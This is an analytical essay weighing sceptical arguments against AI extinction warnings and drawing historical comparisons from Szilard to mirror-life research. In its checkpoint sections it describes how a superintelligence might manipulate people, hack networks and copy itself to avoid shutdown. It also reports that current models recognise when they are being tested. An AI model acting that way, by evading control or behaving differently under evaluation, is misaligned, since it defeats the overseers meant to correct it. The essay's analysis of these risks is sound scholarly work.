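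Early work can also do harm. Ord warned in 2026 that if many years pass without the transformation people have been told to expect, the public may dismiss everything said by those who warned of the risk, leaving them with less influence when it is needed. Anyone who gives a definite date when raising the alarm also risks the credibility of everyone else working on the problem.

The fifth premise is also in doubt for limits on research or use, and anyone proposing such limits has to estimate the benefits that would be lost as well as the danger.

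## Suspect motives and later chances to step in as reasons to dismiss

Some sceptics would dismiss warnings about AI whatever the lead time. They argue that the warnings are a sales pitch, or that people can simply switch off a dangerous machine when it appears. If either is right, it hardly matters whether the machine is five years away or fifty.

### What a speaker's motive can show

A smoke-alarm salesman who says your house is on fire may profit if you believe him, but the house may still be on fire, and you have to look at it to find out.

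*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and then asks why people claim it exists. That question is reasonable once someone has shown the claim to be false, but the answer can't help show that it is false.

Motives do matter when listeners have to take somebody's word for something, and they matter more when the speaker gains from their belief. Take a listener who gives a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. An engineer with nothing to gain would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, her warning should raise the listener's estimate to

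(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47 per cent.

A salesman would warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings bring him business. If the estimate of the danger starts at 10 per cent, his warning raises it only to 13 per cent. His interest makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but the warning still does not lower the estimate, so people are mistaken when they treat a suspect warning as a sign that there is no danger.

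If listeners can check an argument for themselves, the speaker's motive doesn't matter. Wiener's point about the bottle factory, for example, is equally good or bad whoever makes it. But motive can matter when a company has not released a model, because outsiders can't inspect it and have to rely on the company's staff to tell them what it can do. Price and Connelly allow for both situations by counting attacks on a messenger only where they bear on credibility. They add that people who start to disrespect a messenger because they dislike the message should treat their reaction as a danger sign.

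### The charge against the companies

The charge of fear-mongering is most plausible when the people giving the warning run AI companies. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make it at length in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. They object to people who exaggerate the threat in order to terrify the public and politicians, but they do not claim that AI is harmless, and they accept that many of its critics argue calmly. They describe two ways of profiting from the exaggeration.

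In "AI Panic Marketing", a company announces that it is building something godlike and then points to how much it spends on controlling it. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, said that making people fear your work helps convince them it is powerful. One example is OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that the company would devote 20 per cent of its computing power to the problem. Another is a New York Times profile of Anthropic's worried staff, which appeared on the day the company launched a new chatbot.

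"Panic-as-a-Business" describes AI safety work itself as the product being sold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to fight "rogue AI", and the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor said such funding was why so many people had taken up the subject. Newspapers gain as well. A Guardian editor said the paper's worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case ones.

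These examples show that warnings can benefit those who give them, but not that anyone gives them for that reason. A company that sincerely feared superintelligence would also set up a team to control it and talk to reporters about it. The link between danger and investment is also weak. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, AI firms build their pitch to investors on the claim that artificial general intelligence is months or weeks away and will transform society. For that pitch to work, investors have to believe the technology is near and powerful, but they would presumably prefer it to be safe.

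Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. They also point out that executives usually play down the risks of their products, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies sell power, so describing their products as dangerous could attract customers in a way that describing the harms of cigarettes could not. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this defence of those who warn about AI comes partly from one of them.

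### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of using fear to bend regulation to its own advantage. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

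Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the point about start-ups in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), without naming Sacks. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

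The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted this law to crush small rivals. The law exempts them but applies to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year. The point about customers is weaker, since a start-up that pays to use Anthropic's model would not usually train a competing one. The law could still give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals, because a company that has already written safety protocols can comply more cheaply than one that has not. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill. That is consistent with the law favouring Anthropic, but also with the other companies simply disliking regulation.

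Several of the people who joined in had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, ran a competing AI company. If Anthropic was trying to win over its regulators, it was doing poorly with the federal ones. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December Amodei was in Washington trying to mend relations with the White House.

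If Sacks was right about the strategy, it would explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 and would have given lawmakers a reason to read the bill with suspicion. But it would not show that Clark's "creature" is easy to control.

### People with little to sell

Marketing does not easily explain warnings from people who have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, mainly so he could criticise it freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were on the horizon.

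Professors can also gain grants and attention by raising alarm. Hinton admits that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, dismisses the percentages as gut feelings. That is a fair objection to the numbers, and it does not depend on anyone's motive.

Long lists of signatures are weaker evidence than they look. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Most interviewees did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one disagreed with almost every line.

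Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares in order to speak. He resigned in September 2026 after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value under the temporary ban on improving AI that he has suggested, so he seems to be arguing against his own interest.

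Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but it is poor evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs. His testimony is most useful on what he was in a position to hear. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he says that executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If so, they tone down their fears in public, which is the opposite of what AI Panic Marketing would lead one to expect. He had less to say about misconduct, since he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

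Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company that was spreading panic for commercial gain would want its staff to say that it had the danger under control.

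Sceptics in industry have interests too. Sacks was a technology investor. LeCun worked for Meta, as did Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 paper by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should not be a global priority. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three authors hold posts at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Those three presumably face much the same incentives as Bengio, yet they reached the opposite conclusion, so motive poorly explains their disagreement with him.

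A campaign can fairly be accused of fear-mongering in a narrower sense, choosing claims for their effect, even when the danger is real. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter on the website of the training company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Outsiders can sometimes check this accusation by looking at how the campaign chose its slogans.

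### Chances to stop a dangerous machine

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of the later-intervention argument in *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, but "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

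Richards and colleagues develop the argument further. They grant, for the sake of argument, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They argue that it would still need electricity, chips and cables, which people supply, so it would have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to keep the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves, and robots are improving far more slowly than software. Every major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider. They add that "data centers do not build themselves" and that governments can refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

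Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument and reconstruct its premises roughly as follows:

1. Before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, its development has to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision whether to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
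3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

These premises are supposed to show that people can prevent the catastrophe if they decide well. Many people who give these warnings would agree, and the Future of Life Institute's letter was an attempt to use a checkpoint. To dismiss the warnings, a sceptic also has to claim that people will decide well at least once, without much preparation.

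The number of checkpoints makes that claim look safer than it is. If each of five had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the danger, and the chances were independent, all five would fail about once in 3,000 times. But a single mistake can make them all fail. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody recognises the danger until it is too late, the chance of failure is at least 10 per cent, however many checkpoints there are.

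### Before a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues think Pinker's checkpoint, the decision whether to build, is the most promising. It works only if developers can tell that they are about to build something dangerous, and if everyone who could build it chooses not to. They doubt that either condition would be met. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and the tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

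This criticism succeeds because it assumes nothing about superintelligence and concerns researchers and companies as they are now. Coxon's account supports it. He says models now routinely recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes dangerous ones harder to identify. He also says Anthropic is "locked in a race" because its staff believe nobody else will act responsibly.

The letter's failure shows less than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. A company that thought the models of 2023 were harmless had little reason to stop, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave when it could see a danger. Pauses and thresholds that companies set for themselves are a better test of Pinker's advice. Coxon also gives the sceptics some support, since he called recent break-ins by AI agents "warning shots" that make agreements to slow down more thinkable.

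### After a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any remaining checkpoint would stop a superintelligence once somebody has built one. They assume that it would surpass people at planning and persuasion too. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it and break into military networks through flaws nobody else had found. It could also keep copies of itself in many places in case somebody tried to shut it down.

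Part of this is a fair reply to Richards and colleagues, who assume a superintelligence but then seem to forget how capable it would be. They consider that it might talk people into building its power stations, and their remedy is public education and better software, like the training companies give staff against phishing. That may work against human swindlers, but it is an odd defence against something they assume is better than people at almost any cognitive task. The comparison with plants isn't comforting either. People depend on plants for oxygen and have still cleared many forests, and an AI that needed some people alive would not need to keep all of them alive or leave any of them in charge.

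Elsewhere Swoboda and colleagues assume the capabilities that sceptics dispute, so their argument will do little to persuade anyone who doubts that intelligence brings so much power. A machine can exceed everyone at reasoning and still fail to predict a market, if markets are partly unpredictable to any reasoner. It cannot remotely hack a weapon that has no network connection. Copies of a large model need specialised computers, whose owners may notice that something is using them. Swoboda and colleagues also don't explain how a superintelligence would run a chip factory without human workers, so their case depends heavily on its ability to persuade or coerce people.

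Their best point about shutting down an AI applies even to a machine no cleverer than today's. If power grids, payment systems and communications come to depend on an AI, switching it off will cause serious disruption, and the people with the authority to do it will hesitate.

The value of the later checkpoints also depends on how quickly AI improves. Coxon and Hubinger both accept that present models do not threaten extinction, and Coxon told CNN that they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Both worry about systems that improve themselves. People will get practice in stopping weaker systems first if abilities grow slowly, but if abilities grow very quickly, several checkpoints may pass before institutions respond.

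Richards and colleagues describe their checkpoints as red flags that would help to show when the risk had become more pressing. But a red flag is useful only if people have agreed in advance what counts as one, who should watch for it and who has the power to act. Reaching that agreement is early work of the kind that the lead-time argument recommends. Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue, and deny only that the risk deserves the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

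Swoboda and colleagues also examine a sceptical argument from human frailty. It holds that AI endangers humanity only through people's ignorance, carelessness or malice, and that since there are already good reasons to correct those faults, hardly anybody needs to study machines that take over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody may have to study such disasters to learn which faults matter most, and that researchers who each act sensibly could still produce something dangerous together. A defender can call that a failure to coordinate, and so another frailty, but if every disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is too general to act on. The argument is still a good reason to make developers and regulators more careful. But it is hard to combine with the later-intervention argument, because a sceptic who thinks people are the weak point in every AI disaster can't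 easily rely on the same people to notice the danger in time and switch the machine off.

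## Warnings, false alarms and early limits in other fields

History offers some evidence on whether people notice a danger in time and act on it. Physicists, engineers, health officials and biologists have had to decide what to do about harms that nobody could yet prove. Some ignored sound warnings, and others acted on false ones at great cost.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), which carried a cable from London, reported him saying that experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. Accounts of his words differ. In one version he spoke only of the means and knowledge available at the time, and in that case he was right. In another he said that people would probably never control atomic energy well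 enough for it to have commercial value, but Britain opened a nuclear power station 23 years later.

He had good reason for doubt. Physicists of the time split atoms by firing charged particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin a few months earlier, read about the speech in a London newspaper. The year before, he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. It occurred to him that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, might do what charged particles could not, because a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two would release four, and those four would release eight. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, about the number of atoms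 in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know whether such an element existed. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and he looked for £2,000 to have all 92 elements tested in turn. Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, told him that he would have no luck in England with such fantastic ideas. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Much of the patent described reactions that cannot work, and it contained no design for a bomb. Scientists in Germany did not discover fission, the reaction he needed, until the end of 1938. Until then, anyone who judged the patent on its evidence had good reason to side with Rutherford.

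Dafoe and Russell concluded from this episode that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. A safer, narrower conclusion is that Rutherford's expertise helped him assess the methods he knew but was little help in predicting a discovery that nobody had made. Ng was in a similar position in 2015, when he used the algorithms of the day to judge how far away human-level AI was.

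Even after the discovery of fission, good physicists thought a chain reaction unlikely. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of extinction by AI, describes Isidor Rabi asking Enrico Fermi about the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi later led the team that built the first reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

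It is less clear that Szilard's head start made anyone safer. In 1939 he asked physicists to stop publishing their results on neutrons from uranium so that Germany would not learn from them. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published. American journals began to hold back such papers in 1940, after the essential result was already in print. By then Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take an interest in uranium, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He anticipated the danger correctly, but his early start helped produce a weapon rather than a protection against it.

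### A known danger on the eve of a launch

The engineers who warned about the Space Shuttle Challenger based their warnings on a machine already in use rather than a future invention. The Shuttle had flown 24 times, and the rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, had come back from several flights with heat damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the seals failed.

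Price and Connelly recount that Thiokol's managers at first accepted the engineers' advice and formally recommended a delay. A NASA manager then asked whether the company expected him to wait until April, and under that pressure Thiokol's managers reversed their decision.

The evidence was stronger than it looked that night. The presidential commission on the accident later compared seal damage with seal temperature for every earlier flight. It found heat damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. This pattern was hidden before the launch because the discussion had focused on the damaged flights, some of which had taken off in warm weather. The forecast for the Challenger launch was below freezing, far colder than for any previous launch.

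NASA could have avoided the disaster by waiting for a warmer day, so this was an unusually easy chance to intervene late. The people who knew the seals best saw the danger and had hours to persuade those in charge. Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, so that the engineers had to prove it was unsafe to fly. The case counts against any argument for later intervention that assumes people will act once a danger is visible, but it can't show how often they fail to. NASA had already postponed this launch several times for other reasons, and successful postponements seldom become case histories.

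### How many alarms turn out to be false

The EU's European Environment Agency has published two large collections of missed warnings. Many of them concern the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before they have scientific proof. The first collection appeared in 2001 with 14 case studies that "highlight regulatory inaction" with costly consequences, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In one of them, British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The agency says the second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), shows how damaging it can be to misuse or neglect the principle.

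Every case in the first volume was a missed warning. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner write that the editors had invited industry to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. The chapter builds on a 2007 review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, finding 88 alleged cases of unnecessary precaution.

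Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They defined high confidence as a probability of at least 67 per cent. Where international scientific bodies had reviewed the evidence, they relied on those reviews first. This table counts the cases in their published list.

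| Category | Cases | Reason for the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority took action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic overlooked another hazard | Nuclear power |
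| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Authorities acted, and the suspected risk was not there | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted. Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but this does not mean that 95 per cent of warnings are sound, because the researchers started from complaints about over-regulation and measured how many met a strict definition of a false positive. The rate also depends on how the undecided cases are counted. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false, one in eight was false. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 88, or 41 per cent, would be false positives.

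Cox (2007) disputed these verdicts in *Regulatory False Positives*. Cox praised the idea of the review but objected that Hansen and colleagues had called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, they sometimes treated an ambiguous statistical association as a cause, and sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, which would explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

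The definition also excludes alarms that did damage without any action by regulators. Many British parents kept their children from having the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because of its supposed link with autism. In the ordinary sense, that was a false alarm on which people acted, but it does not count under the definition because no authority withdrew the vaccine.

Global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer are both among the 88 alleged false positives, so some of the people who complained about over-regulation were poor judges of which alarms were false. The review is good evidence that lists of supposed scares need checking, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate that anyone could apply to AI.

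### The swine flu campaign of 1976

One of the four accepted false positives shows how a reasonable precaution can go wrong. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists knew that new strains often appeared at low levels late in one season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and every earlier new strain they knew of had caused one.

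Hansen and Tickner report that one member of the committee that advised on vaccines suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed his suggestion. A few members considered it during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. They had some evidence for this, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying that he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it".

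About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The federal government spent roughly $200 million, including legal costs and compensation.

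Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision was not obviously wrong given the science of the time. But the planners treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Making it cost money but let them decide later whether to use it, whereas nobody could undo an injection. Before the campaign began, the planners also learned that British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and that four had developed only minor symptoms. The adviser who wanted to store the vaccine had proposed a conditional precaution, and such results strengthened the case for it.

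### Famine forecasts and the year 2000

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, left much less room for new evidence. He opened his book *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, but the world's death rate continued to fall. Farmers in India and Pakistan adopted new varieties of wheat with far higher yields, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

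The alarm also did harm. Ehrlich supported a proposal to deny food aid to countries he thought were beyond saving, including India. Fear of overpopulation made coercion easier to defend. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. Ehrlich did not design that policy, and India's leaders had worried about population long before his book, so it is hard to say how much influence he had.

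The research that produced the new wheat began in Mexico in the 1940s, more than 20 years before Ehrlich published, so his defenders can't easily claim that his warning failed because people responded to it. The plant breeders support the lead-time argument better than Ehrlich does. They worked for decades on a general problem without a predicted date for the disaster, and they had seed ready when India needed it.

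The year-2000 computer problem is harder to classify. Programmers had saved memory by storing a year as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer was warning about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s. By common estimates, they then spent $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide.

The Y2K bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. The United States could not use images from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages for months and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

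Many people concluded that the Y2K danger had been a hoax, while others concluded that the repairs had worked. Sceptics have good evidence, since Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain and did not suffer noticeably more. But those countries are a poor comparison because they depended less on old custom-built software and benefited when manufacturers elsewhere repaired products they also used.

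Engineers who set clocks forward to test their systems for the year 2000 found real errors. Nobody knows how many of those errors would have caused serious harm, or how many a technician could have fixed cheaply after they appeared. Finding out would have required leaving a random selection of comparable systems unrepaired, and no bank or power company would have agreed to that. The quiet new year could therefore mean that the repairs prevented a disaster, that they wasted a great deal of money, or that they did each in different systems.

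### The Collingridge dilemma and the Asilomar conference

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its direction easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other parts of society depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century royal commission on the motor car. Its members could have shaped the whole system of roads and cities, but they thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

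The Collingridge dilemma counts against both regulating a technology early and waiting, because early rules may address the wrong harm and late ones may no longer be workable. Collingridge advised decision makers to prefer options they could easily correct and to actively look for signs of their own mistakes.

Biologists followed something like this advice before he published it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

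In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging a potential danger and had not demonstrated one. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

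The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged more dangerous. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. Other risky experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed conditions for the research it funded.

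The NIH loosened its rules as evidence arrived. At a 1977 workshop, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become an epidemic germ. Other researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the combination much less infectious than the virus itself. The changes began in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The limits had not stopped the technology from becoming useful. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

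James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The experiments may have been safe, but the signatories could not have known that in 1974, and they chose a limit that was easy to lift. The organisers are more open to criticism for keeping biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was running a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

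Asilomar is a less helpful precedent for a danger that would take longer to understand. Researchers could test the main fear within a few years, using ordinary animals and secure laboratories. Most of them also needed public grants, so the NIH could enforce its conditions without a new law.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

A group of biologists recently asked for a much earlier limit. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but no one has made a mirror organism.

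In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe. Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts* reports that they thought a viable mirror microbe was probably "at least a decade away". They feared that it would evade many immune defences, which recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly leave it alone. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They saw limited benefits, since chemists can make mirror molecules by other means.

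Several of the scientists were arguing against their own plans, which makes their warning hard to explain as marketing. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that those who changed their minds included recipients of a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build synthetic mirror cells. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018, and that they do not call for bans often or lightly.

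The evidence on mirror bacteria is indirect, and nobody knows how infectious they would be. Asimov Press found the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the scientists' 300-page technical report. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who works on mirror-image systems, supported a cautious approach but told Chemistry World that he did not think anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. In an article from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), Dr Perrin objected that the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might still work. A German government advisory committee on biological safety independently examined the analysis in 2025 and backed its main findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

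Unlike Berg's successors, these scientists can't settle the main question by experiment, because that would require creating the organism. They can still test parts of their argument safely, for instance by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, and they recommended such research.

### What institutions have done about mirror life

Officials and scientific bodies responded quickly, though most of them have only given advice. The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts in January 2025. The government's notes from the meeting, *Mirror life*, stress the need to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself, so that rules against self-copying forms do not block useful work on the molecules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*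 reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A biosecurity expert told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

Governments and the United Nations went further in 2026. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It also called for a global forum to define red lines well before the technology becomes feasible, according to the United Nations University. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by the co-hosts of a conference in Singapore that September, reports that in July the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No binding global ban exists, and many of the restrictions do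 not cover privately funded research.

Scientists also disagree about where to stop on the path to a mirror bacterium. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which would make a mirror cell's proteins. Stopping there would leave a wide margin of safety but rule out a tool that could make useful mirror molecules. A later line would preserve those benefits but leave fewer steps between permitted research and a living organism. This is a mild form of the Collingridge dilemma, since the scientists think they already know what the harm would be. One proposal, published in The Straits Times, is to increase scrutiny in stages as researchers combine more of the necessary abilities.

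There may also be less time to set safeguards than people first believed, according to the Straits Times article. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living components, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the article does not classify it as alive. The article also cites Amodei's view that a sufficiently powerful AI could make a mirror bacterium possible sooner.

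Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column from May 2026, lists five conditions that made the halt in mirror-life research possible:

- Researchers in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had not put money into making mirror organisms.
- So few people worked on the problem that they could reach an agreement among themselves.
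- No government thought it had to build a mirror organism before its rivals did.
- The scientists who had started the work were willing to give it up.

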